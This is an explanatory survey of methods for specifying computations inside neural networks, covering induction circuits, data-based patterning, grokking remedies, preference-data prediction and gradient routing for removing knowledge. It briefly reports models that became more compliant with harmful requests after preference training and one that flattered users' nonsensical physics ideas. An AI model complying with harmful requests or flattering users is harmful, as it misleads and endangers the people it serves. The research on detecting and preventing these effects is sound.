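# Specifying and Training Multi-Step Computations in Neural Networks

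## What it means to specify a computation inside a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Developers usually set the weights by training rather than by hand. They start with random weights, run the network on training examples, and score the outputs with a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are wrong. For example, a language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the training text. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction: w ← w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss and η is a small step size.

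The training loss depends only on a network's outputs, so training can settle on any internal computation that produces good ones. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". People who want to know which computation a network carries out therefore usually train it first and analyze it afterwards. Specifying a computation means stating in advance what should happen inside the network, then getting the weights to implement it. This already works for some simple cases, but it is harder for multi-step computations, in which later steps use the results of earlier ones.

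### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets later layers read whatever earlier layers have added.

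An attention head moves information from one position to another. At every position, it multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score for positions i and j is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j, divided by a constant. Softmax turns the scores for position i into positive shares that add up to one. The head averages the values according to these shares, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the residual stream at position i. The head "attends" to position j when j has most of the total share. Language models block attention to later positions because those hold the text still to come.

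Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) neurons process each position separately. A block of them computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the residual stream at that position and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as max(0, x). Each neuron responds to one pattern in h and adds a fixed vector in proportion to its response. Apart from some rescaling, a whole layer computes h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′). After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into next-token probabilities.

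A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and the number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can contain. A model can get more steps by writing intermediate results as text before its answer, which is called a chain of thought, but a computation that has to fit inside one forward pass can't use this method.

### The induction circuit

A circuit is a set of connected network parts that together carry out one computation. The standard small example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLP neurons. It continues repetitions by predicting that if the current token has occurred before, the token that followed it then will follow it again.

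In the text A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token, the correct next token is C because C followed the earlier B. The circuit predicts C as follows.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and writes the identity of that earlier token into the residual stream. The third position now holds two pieces of information: the token here is C, and the token before it was B.
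2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the last token, B, and compares it with keys made from the "token before" information. Only the third position follows a B, so the head attends there.
3. The same head copies the token it finds at that position, C, into the prediction.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The heads still attended to the right places. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models, which have more layers and MLP neurons, but Barez and colleagues hold that the core principle stays the same.

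This small computation is a composition of two steps, because the match in the second layer depends on a mark that the first layer puts there. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer cannot solve the task unless it is very large. For an input of n tokens, the product of the number of heads, the vector size and the bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector size and roughly log n bits of precision.

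Their short proof uses an input in which every second position holds an arbitrary bit, one question mark comes just before one of the bits, and another comes at the end. The correct prediction is the bit that followed the first question mark. In a single layer, each token contributes to the sum at the final position independently of its neighbours, so the bits' combined contribution is the same wherever the first question mark stands. That contribution must therefore contain enough information to recover any of the bits, but the heads together can carry only a limited amount. A two-layer network avoids the problem because its first layer copies information about the preceding token into each bit's position.

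### Behaviour is not the same as circuit

What a network outputs on a class of inputs is its behaviour, whatever happens inside. The two can come apart in either direction.

The same behaviour can come from different circuits. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a second way to do induction in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The earlier head attends from the current token to its previous copy and retrieves that copy's position in the text. The later head shifts the position forward by one and reads the token there. Both circuits make the same predictions, but the intermediate result here is a position, whereas in the first circuit it is a mark on the neighbouring token. This difference doesn't matter if the goal is only to continue repeated text, but editing the intermediate result requires knowing which circuit the network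 uses.

Two networks can agree on all the training data and differ elsewhere, which is the more worrying case for specification. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to sort strings of parentheses into valid and invalid. Two rules fitted the million training strings equally well. Equal-Count accepts a string with as many closing as opening parentheses. Nested also requires that, reading from the left, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. Equal-Count accepts the string ))((, for example, but Nested rejects it, and the researchers kept all such strings out of the training set.

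All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those used in training. On 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, they fell into three distinct groups: some followed Equal-Count, some followed Nested, and a few used only the first symbol. Those few were all one-layer networks trained without weight decay (a pressure towards small weights). The first-symbol rule gets half of the invalid training strings wrong, so these networks cannot have been using it on familiar inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that it comes from a circuit that formed early in training, and that later training suppressed the circuit on familiar strings without removing it. These are toy networks, but the researchers also found a split between two rules in 79 small language models that turned English statements into questions. In both cases, more testing on data like the training data would not have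 revealed that the networks followed different rules.

### Four forms of specification

The parentheses data was itself a specification of what was wanted, but a loose one. Examples fix the outputs only for the listed inputs, and the rest depends on which solution training happens to find. Examples are the only option when nobody can write down the rule, which is probably why almost all machine learning relies on them.

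A program is a much stricter specification, since it fixes the steps as well as the answers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects recipes for encoding algorithms directly in a transformer's weights. The recipes use attention heads for lookups and averages and MLP neurons for comparisons and Boolean logic, with rules for joining the pieces. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) compiled arithmetic circuits into already trained language models without any training examples. Specifying a computation this way requires a known program, which exists for multiplication but not for tact.

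A description in words takes less work to write but leaves more decisions to whoever implements it. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) gave an AI agent written briefs, some of which stated only what a new circuit must compute and left its design to the agent. Words can be ambiguous even for something as simple as induction. "Predict what followed this token before" could mean what followed it most recently or what followed it most often. Yang and colleagues build both versions and run them on the string ACABDACDCA. The predictions differ only at the ninth of the ten positions, a C. The earlier Cs were followed first by A and then by D, so the most-recent version predicts D. The most-frequent version has a tie, which it breaks alphabetically in favour of A.

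The fourth form is a causal model, a diagram of intermediate quantities and how each depends on the others. It specifies which steps must happen but not where in the network they happen. For example, a causal model for adding three numbers might specify that the network sums the first two and then adds the third. To test this, we run the network on 1, 2, 3 and again on 4, 5, 6. We then replace the internal value that supposedly holds the first sum in the first run, which should be 3, with its counterpart from the second run, which should be 9. If the network follows the model, the first run now outputs 12. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. Barez and colleagues describe it as a way to test whether internal values correspond to the variables of a higher-level account. Inputs and outputs alone can't show whether they do, because a network that adds the numbers in another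 order gets the same sums.

### Five demands on any method

However precise the specification, a method can still fail to deliver it, and there are five separate places where that happens.

1. The computation has to be expressible, meaning that some setting of the network's weights carries it out. A small one-layer transformer fails here on long induction inputs, whatever data it trains on. Expressibility often has a length attached as well: Yang and colleagues allow a construction to use different weights for each maximum input length, so a construction for inputs up to that length promises nothing about longer ones.

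2. It has to get into the weights. In the parentheses experiments, two- and three-layer transformers could hold the Nested rule, since some of them learned it. Others ended up with Equal-Count, and the random seed was part of the reason. A computation is learnable if gradient-based training reaches a suitable setting of the weights with feasible data and time. Methods that write weights directly can skip that condition, but they have to find the right weights some other way.

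3. It has to be correct beyond the inputs that anyone tested. As a comparison for the agent's work, Rivadeneira Quintero trained a LoRA, a small low-rank addition to a model's otherwise fixed weights, on 25,600 addition problems with numbers of up to 12 digits. In the larger of two models it got 91.5% right at those lengths, 13.0% at 13 to 20 digits and nothing at 21 to 30. The agent's own addition circuits scored 100% at every length up to 30. Even they come without a proof. A run of five to eight neighbouring columns whose digits each sum to 9 can break the carrying, and random test problems rarely contain one.

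4. It should have no side effects, that is, no change in the network's behaviour outside the intended task. One check is to compare next-token probabilities on unrelated text before and after the change. Rivadeneira Quintero did this on about a million tokens of Wikipedia articles. The LoRAs shifted the probabilities. The agent's combined circuits left them exactly as they were in the host model, the trained model that received them, when it ran at the same numerical precision. This is strong evidence about ordinary prose and weaker evidence about text that resembles the task, which can still switch a circuit on by mistake.

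5. It has to work alongside other added computations and survive further training. During development, one of the agent's modules (a group of added weights for one task) switched on at every line break and broke another module. Further training is a problem for every method. As Barez and colleagues point out, an evaluation describes the model as it was at the time, and guarantees decay as the weights change.

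Existing methods differ widely in how much they add to a network. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) only made the induction circuit form earlier and more strongly in a language model with 3 million weights, by giving certain training tokens more influence on the loss. By contrast, Rivadeneira Quintero's agent wrote exact multiplication of numbers of up to 20 digits into two models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. Neither model could previously multiply the longer numbers, even with a chain of thought.

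## Using training data to choose which algorithm forms, and when

In January 2026, Wang and Murfet introduced patterning, a method for calculating which change to the training data would produce a desired change inside a network. They used it to calculate which tokens would strengthen the induction circuit instead of picking them by hand. Patterning can speed up or delay a circuit's formation, and it can steer training towards one of several solutions that fit the data equally well. Other researchers have worked only on timing, mostly by changing the training process rather than the data.

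### Working backwards from structure to data

Patterning needs measurable quantities that reflect a network's internal structure, which Wang and Murfet call observables. For each attention head, they hold all the other weights at their trained values and average how much the loss rises over many settings of the head's own weights near the trained ones. Low-loss settings count more in this average, because the probability of a setting w is proportional to prior(w) × exp(−nβL(w)), where L is the loss, n is the amount of data and β is a constant that controls how strongly low loss counts. The average reflects how freely the head's weights can change without making the network worse. The averages for all the heads form a vector μ.

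A susceptibility is the rate at which one of these averages changes when the mix of training data changes slightly. The term comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility describes how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field. *Structural Inference* (2025) adapted the idea to language models, replacing the field with a change in the data and the magnetisation with one component's loss.

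Estimating susceptibilities doesn't require retraining the network on every possible mix. For a head C and a token y in context x, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where φ is the rise in loss from varying the head, ℓ is the loss on that one token, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Wang and Murfet take many small gradient steps with random noise around the trained weights, record both quantities at each step and calculate how they vary together.

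These numbers form a matrix χ with one row per observable and one column per token. If dh lists small changes in how much each token counts in training, then dμ = χ dh gives the resulting changes in the observables. Patterning starts with the desired dμ and computes dh = χ† dμ, where χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ. This dh is the smallest change in the data that produces the desired dμ or, if none does, comes as close as possible.

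Some effects are impossible, and the singular value decomposition shows which. It splits the matrix into separate pairings, χ = Σ σₖuₖvₖᵀ, where vₖ is a pattern in the data, uₖ is a pattern across the observables, and σₖ is how strongly the data pattern moves the observables. The best change in the data is then

dh = Σ (1/σₖ) ⟨uₖ, dμ⟩ vₖ,

summed over the pairings with σₖ above zero. The angle brackets give the part of the target that lies along uₖ. A small σₖ calls for a large change in the data, and a target that has no part along any of these uₖ is out of reach.

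For example, suppose there are two heads and two kinds of text, and both rows of χ are (2, 1). Giving the two kinds of text extra weight h₁ and h₂ changes both observables by 2h₁ + h₂. The smallest reweighting that raises both by 1 is h₁ = 0.4 and h₂ = 0.2. No reweighting can raise one and lower the other, because each kind of text affects both heads equally. If we ask for a rise of 1 in the first observable and none in the second, the formula gives weights that raise both by 0.5. Adding a third kind of text that affects the heads differently would solve the problem.

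### Why simpler solutions win ties

Patterning can also target whole solutions instead of single heads. For this, Wang and Murfet use the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures a solution's complexity from the shape of the loss around it. Take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's own, then halve ε and see how much of that volume remains. The LLC is

λ = −lim log₂[vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)]

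as ε goes to zero. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc with area πε, so halving ε halves the area and λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² and the other weight has no effect, the region is a strip of width 2√ε. Halving ε divides its area by only √2, so λ is 1/2. The second solution is simpler in the sense that only one weight has to be right.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian learning, connects this number to how probable a solution is. After n training examples, the region around a solution has a free energy of about

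F ≈ nL + λ log n,

with smaller terms left out, and its probability is proportional to e^(−F). The loss usually dominates because n grows much faster than log n. But if two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC is more probable by a factor of about n raised to the difference between the LLCs. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1, it is about 10,000 times as probable. To favour one of two equally accurate solutions, then, a developer can look for data that makes the other one more complex.

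Networks train by gradient descent, though, and *You Are What You Eat* (2025) cautions that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights. Wang and Murfet treat it as a hypothesis that the weights it finds match the most probable ones. Even so, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) lists experiments in which the theory was a useful guide to trained networks.

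### More induction heads, or none

The language model in the induction experiment has two layers of eight attention heads, so each token has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. The strongest pattern in the susceptibilities accounts for about 96% of their variation. The second accounts for only about 2%, but earlier research had linked it to induction. It separates tokens that continue a repetition from other tokens, and the heads of the induction circuit from other heads. Wang and Murfet scored every training token on this second pattern. They multiplied the loss on the tokens most typical of induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4, left the loss on clearly unrelated tokens unchanged, and used intermediate multipliers for the rest. They trained four new models for each setting.

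At 0, induction heads hardly formed. At 1, which is ordinary training, models typically had one induction head and sometimes two. At 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier and attended more strongly to earlier repetitions, and models trained at 4 often had three.

The experiment matters more as a check on the measurements than for its result. The measurements identified the right tokens without a definition of induction, and changing those tokens had the predicted effect. It isn't surprising that a circuit fails to form when training ignores the tokens it would help to predict, and anyone who knows what induction is could probably get a similar result by looking for repeated phrases.

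Training at 0 also had side effects on how the heads responded to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. On the original text, ordinary training reached a lower loss than any of the three altered versions. Calculating enough susceptibilities for the method took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall in larger models, because the computation needed to measure a model grows roughly in proportion to its size, while the computation needed to train it grows with the square of its size. They have not yet shown this for patterning itself.

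### Steering between two rules for parentheses

The parenthesis task of Li and colleagues is a harder test because the Equal-Count and Nested rules both fit all the training data. On strings where the rules disagree, such as ))((, a network that follows Nested has an accuracy near 1, and one that follows Equal-Count is near 0.

Wang and Murfet took three trained networks from each end of this range and measured how 1,024 training strings affected their LLCs. The wanted change was a lower LLC for one rule and a higher one for the other. Under simplifying assumptions, the formula then says to add strings in proportion to the gap between their two susceptibilities. Two recognisable types of string had large gaps:

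- "Almost nested" strings are valid except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in (()))). The calculation predicted that they would make the Nested solution more complex.
- "Almost equal" strings have two more of one symbol than of the other, and their running count of openings minus closings is below zero at least as often as above it, as in ))(). The calculation predicted that they would make the Equal-Count solution more complex.

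Both rules correctly reject both types, so adding them gives no information about the disputed strings. Wang and Murfet built one new training set by replacing some of the original invalid strings with many copies of each type, and trained 100 networks on every version.

| Training set | Effect on the LLCs | Mean accuracy on disputed strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (baseline) | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" strings | Rose for Nested, barely changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
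| Extra "almost equal" strings | Fell for both, and fell more for Nested | 0.497 |

As the theory predicted, the "almost nested" strings raised the complexity of the Nested solution, and all 100 networks ended up with Equal-Count. Although Nested is the rule for validity, a network that follows it presumably needs more precise weights to reject strings that resemble valid ones.

The "almost equal" strings shifted the balance towards Nested, as intended, but they did so by making both solutions simpler, Nested more so. They were expected to make Equal-Count more complex. Wang and Murfet suggest that the linear formula may have been inaccurate here, since it strictly holds only for infinitesimal changes and theirs were large. I think this is a partial failure of the theory, because if Equal-Count's LLC had fallen more than Nested's, the same strings could have pushed networks towards Equal-Count.

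The two effects also differed in size. Wang and Murfet attribute this to rarity, since adding examples of a rare type changes the data more. Among 100,000 random strings, about 500 are "almost nested" and about 3,700 are "almost equal". With a mean of 0.497, a developer who wants Nested has a large risk of getting Equal-Count from any single training run. If the correct labels for strings on which the rules disagree are available, adding some of those strings to the training set is much simpler. Patterning is more interesting when those labels aren't available, because it shifted the outcome using only strings on which the rules agree.

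### Reaching the general rule sooner

A network may also either memorise its training examples or learn to compute the answers. In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that small transformers could memorise their training data early and then, after a long period with no visible progress, suddenly start answering new examples correctly. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

The standard task is modular addition, where the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed prime. With the prime 97, for example, 60 + 50 gives 13. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) notes that such tasks have finitely many possible inputs, so researchers can test every one they left out of training. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 9,409 possible pairs. Such networks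 memorise the training pairs within a few hundred epochs (passes over the data). Howe's ordinary runs took a median of 19,950 epochs to reach 95% accuracy on the other pairs.

The general solution is a small multi-step computation. The network represents each number as a position on a circle, using values such as cos ωa and sin ωa. It combines the positions through identities such as cos ω(a+b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb, then reads off the answer. Going once around the circle is equivalent to subtracting 97. According to earlier work that Howe summarises, this circuit grows gradually while test accuracy is still flat, and accuracy jumps when training removes the memorised answers.

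An early way to shorten the wait for generalisation was to amplify the slow part of the gradient. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, reasoned that fast changes in the gradient lead to memorisation and slow ones to generalisation. At every step they took the average of the last 100 gradients, multiplied it by five and added it to the current gradient. Using the slow part alone didn't work. On multiplication modulo 97, their method cut the time to reach 95% accuracy from 39,890 iterations to 2,940, or to 1,920 if they switched it on only after the network had memorised the data. When they added weight decay, the speed-up reached about 50 times in iterations and 20 times in computing time.

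Such figures depend heavily on the setup. In Howe's experiments, which used strong weight decay throughout, a version of Grokfast cut the typical time by only about a quarter.

### Rounding errors and growing weights

Part of the delay comes from the way computers calculate the loss. Once a network answers every training example correctly, doubling all its output scores changes none of its answers, but it lowers the loss by making the network more confident. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that after memorisation the gradient points largely in the direction that scales up these scores, which usually means making the existing weights larger.

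Eventually the scores grow so large that the model stops learning because of rounding. The probability of the correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is its margin over the other answers. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + e^(−m) rounds to exactly 1 once m exceeds about 16.6. The computed loss is then zero, and so is the gradient with respect to the correct answer's score.

Prieto and colleagues tested a remedy for each problem. StableMax replaces the exponential function in softmax with one that grows much more slowly, which avoids the rounding error. It produced grokking without weight decay in settings where networks otherwise stayed at chance. Their other remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that only rescales the weights:

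g − (w·g / w·w) w,

where g is the gradient and w is the vector of weights. With it, a transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 perfectly within 400 iterations, with no separate memorisation phase.

Rounding also causes sudden spikes in the loss during long training runs. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) showed that the spikes disappear if the loss calculation alone uses 64-bit numbers. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, fixed the problem without extra precision. The gradient for the correct answer is usually computed as 1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1, where m is the margin, and this rounds to zero when m is very large. They avoid the rounding by using the equivalent expression −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)). On addition modulo 31, this raised average test accuracy from 94.3% to 100%, compared with 97.3% for StableMax. On a harder task without weight decay, a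 spike cut the standard version's accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the corrected version reached 85%. Barron and colleagues note that such extreme margins are uncommon in ordinary large-scale training, so the fix probably matters most for small experiments like these.

Numerical errors don't explain every delay, and several other changes shorten it:

- Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, make learning proceed at the same speed along all the main directions of the gradient. In some cases this removes the plateau completely.
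- *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025) compared two standard training algorithms over several tasks. Networks grokked after 103 epochs on average with Muon and after 153 with AdamW.
- *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) found that limiting the size of the network's internal vectors removed the delay on modular addition and multiplication.
- Howe held the overall size of the weights down during training. Every run grokked, with a median speed-up of 8.6 times.

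The delay also depends on the task. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) attributes the delay to memorising solutions having much larger weights than general ones. It reports delays about 3.5 times as long for modular multiplication as for addition, and none for sparse parity, where the network must determine whether a few chosen bits contain an odd number of ones. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model in which the starting weights, signal strength, regularisation and amount of data jointly set the delay. Changing how the inputs are encoded can also remove the delay. When Prieto and colleagues represented each number by a short random binary code instead of giving it its own input, memorising became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together.

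None of these remedies includes any information about the circuit that should form. Howe also tried supplying some by adding a second loss that pulled together the internal vectors of examples in the same group. When each group contained pairs with the same sum modulo 97, 22 of 30 runs generalised within 50,000 epochs. With groups based on a − b, which uses the same positions on a circle but combines them differently, 14 of 15 runs did. With random groups, none of 20 did.

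The hint made some runs up to 2.75 times faster, but only when it gave the correct groups. Even a correct hint about the intermediate structure made training less reliable, because some runs with it failed to generalise, while all ten runs without a hint succeeded. The failures apparently occurred because the extra loss also enlarged the weights. Howe eliminated the failures by limiting that growth.

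Grokking's relevance to large language models is less clear. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) explains that these models usually see each training text about once, so there is no long period of repetition after memorisation. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar delay by comparing grammar examples whose key phrase had appeared in recent training text with examples whose phrase had not. Models learned to judge the second group later for all five grammatical phenomena tested. This result does not show that the remedies for modular arithmetic would shorten the delay in language models.

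### Predicting what preference data will teach

Better evidence that the effects of data can be predicted before training comes from work at larger scale. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which developers use to shape a language model's answers after its initial training. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The researchers, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs.

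Before DPO, they ran the pairs through the model and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They grouped related features and measured which groups were more active on chosen than on rejected answers. For example, if religious vocabulary is more common in the chosen answers on some topic, they predict that the model will use more of it on that topic after training.

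They then trained the model and compared its new answers with the predictions. Across groups of features, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). They accounted for 58% when the changes depended on a particular kind of prompt, partly because such prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test used prompts from Dolci itself, so it is weaker evidence of how the model would behave on very different inputs.

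Some predictions revealed unwanted behavior. Dolci contains pairs in which the chosen answer complies with a harmful request, often because the request has a fictional setting, and after training, the model complied with harmful requests more often. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* also describes a model that praised users for nonsensical physics ideas after training, although general tests had shown almost no increase in flattery.

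Knowing about an effect doesn't always make it preventable. Bhalla and colleagues subtracted a score for an unwanted concept from the training reward, with some success. This made models of 7 to 70 billion weights refuse harmful requests more often without refusing many more harmless ones. But attempts to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, usually reduced other kinds too. Of four unwanted behaviours tied to particular prompts, only made-up web links on sensitive topics fell by a statistically reliable amount.

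The method also works at a different level from patterning, because it predicts which concepts will become more common in a model's answers but not which circuit will produce them. *Concept Influence* (2026) has a similar focus. It combines internal directions for concepts with gradients to find the training examples behind a behaviour.

### When training doesn't already reach the solution

Patterning can only target structure that some network already has. Wang and Murfet measured the induction susceptibilities in a model that had learned induction, and the parenthesis susceptibilities in networks that had learned each rule. If no available network has learned an algorithm, its susceptibilities can't be measured, so patterning has no row of χ to invert.

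Preference training has a related limit. In theory, the best model under a reward r gives an answer y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the original model and β controls how far training may move away from it. This makes some existing answers more likely and others less likely. An answer that the original model almost never gives will stay rare unless its reward is enormous. Bhalla and colleagues had to allow for this when they planted artificial traits in a model to test their method, such as a habit of mentioning goblins. The original model lacked some of the traits, so they first taught them with ordinary example answers and only then used DPO.

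New training data can sometimes create structure that reweighting existing data can't. Wang and Murfet noticed that their language model's responses to a space depended on how many spaces came before it. To get the same structure for another symbol, they replaced half of the closing curly brackets in the training text with runs of up to 50 brackets. The retrained model's responses to brackets then varied with the length of the run, as the original model's responses to spaces had. They had chosen this new structure in advance, although they had an existing example to copy and did not specify the circuit behind it.

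Adding examples of a missing skill is the more common approach, and it usually helps. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) tested it on the nine grammatical patterns that a small GPT-2 model got wrong more often than chance. When examples of the relevant pattern made up 1% of the training data, the model improved on eight of the nine, though a couple stayed below chance. The exception tested whether a word such as "herself" matches the right noun when another noun is closer. The researchers don't know why it didn't improve, but suspect that the model would need many more examples.

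## Controlling what each training example teaches and where it is stored

Changing the training data affects what a network learns but not where the network stores it, because in ordinary training every example can change every weight. It also doesn't separate two lessons that always occur in the same example. Selective learning methods address these problems. Gradient routing limits which weights an example can change, so developers can later delete those weights and whatever they contain. Inoculation prompting lets all the weights change, but adds an instruction during training that makes the network less likely to show an unwanted trait when the instruction is absent.

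### Blocking part of the gradient

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) changes only the backward pass, the stage of training that computes how each weight affects the loss. A mask multiplies the gradient at chosen points, usually by 1 or 0. Different examples get different masks, so each kind of data can update a different part of the network.

For example, suppose a network has two blocks of weights, A and B, and trains on texts about cooking and chemistry. Each block has one weight per subject, the output is the sum of the two weights for the text's subject, and the correct output is always 1. If all four weights start at 0, ordinary training raises each to 0.5, and deleting B halves the output on both subjects. With gradient routing, cooking texts change only A and chemistry texts change only B. A's cooking weight and B's chemistry weight rise to 1, and the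 other two stay at 0. Deleting B then reduces the output on chemistry texts to 0 and leaves the output on cooking texts at 1.

Real data is harder to separate because different subjects share features. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the encoding and 5 to 9 to the other. A separate decoder that saw only the second half of the encoding could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This clean split also required a penalty on large values in the encoding. Without routing, a network trained on only half of the digits can reconstruct the other half quite well.

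### Absorption

Developers can't label every relevant text in a large training set, so gradient routing would be of little use if it worked only on labelled examples. Cloud and colleagues found that what the network learns from related unlabelled examples also tends to be stored in the chosen block, an effect they call absorption. They suggest that labelled examples first create useful features in the block, and that these features then help to predict related unlabelled examples. That would leave less error on those examples, so training would do less to build the same features in the rest of the network.

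In the cooking and chemistry example, suppose half of the chemistry texts have no label and so update both blocks. A's chemistry weight rises half as fast as B's, so A ends up with a third of the total. Discarding the labelled texts would be worse, because the network would still learn chemistry in full from the rest. A's share is much smaller if each block's output is the product of two weights, as when a signal passes through two layers. The gradient for each weight is then proportional to the other weight, so the block with larger weights learns faster. If these weights all start at 0.01, A ends up with about 1% of the total.

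Cloud and colleagues saw absorption in a language model with 303 million weights. They routed a single token, "California", to one entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, the output tokens most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. An older method that gives each subject its own module didn't absorb unlabelled examples, because it uses only one module at a time and the labelled module can't reduce the error on texts it never processes.

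In the early results, deletion also considerably harmed general performance. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA", in a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting the chosen block worsened predictions slightly more on ordinary web text than on text about biological hazards. After brief retraining, the loss was 0.03 above its original level on web text and 0.18 above it on the hazardous text. This comparison is somewhat uneven because the retraining used many web texts but only two hazardous ones.

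### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a less damaging version called selective gradient masking.

1. Before training, reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer. These are the forget-weights.
2. On an example labelled as belonging to the unwanted topic, run the whole network and compute all the gradients, but set the gradients of all the other weights to zero. Only the forget-weights change.
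3. On an example labelled as harmless, set the forget-weights to zero before running the network. The other weights learn to manage without them.
4. On an unlabelled example, train normally.
5. After training, set the forget-weights to zero permanently.

Unlike the second step, the earlier method blocked gradients at activations, the outputs of neurons or layers. The gradient of a weight leading out of a neuron is the neuron's activation times the gradient arriving from later layers. Blocking the gradient at the neuron doesn't affect this product, so the unwanted example still changes the outgoing weight. The block also cuts off part of the gradient to earlier layers, which distorts the updates to the forget-weights there. Selective gradient masking avoids both problems by computing every gradient correctly and discarding the unwanted ones just before the update.

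Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. Data filtering, which leaves out the stories labelled as Spanish, quickly became less effective when some Spanish stories were unlabelled. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering at every labelling error rate they tried. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, it removed almost as much as a perfect filter. However, the masked model's English at the end of training was only about as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through.

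They also measured leakage, the share of the unlabelled Spanish that effectively reached the other weights. In one run, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens had the same effect as 965,000 tokens in ordinary training, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage stayed below 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. The gradients supported the absorption account, since Spanish text without masking changed the forget-weights much more than the other weights, relative to their size.

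In the second, more realistic test, a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier picked out the biology articles, but some biology remained in articles on other topics. For comparison, a weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did, and between the two on the neighbouring subjects. On general topics, the masked model did slightly worse than an ordinarily trained model, equivalent to losing 5 to 6% of the training compute. Both filtered models did slightly better than the ordinary one, because they used the time saved to train on other articles.

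Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on biology until it matched a model with nothing removed. This took only 50 steps after RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal vectors for a topic. It took 325 steps with the weak filter and 350 with either the strict filter or masking. The masked model may have resisted retraining partly because it was slightly worse overall. Its advantage over a weakly filtered model that was equally good on general topics disappeared in the later stages of retraining. The experiments also measured loss rather than performance on dangerous tasks, for which the models were too small.

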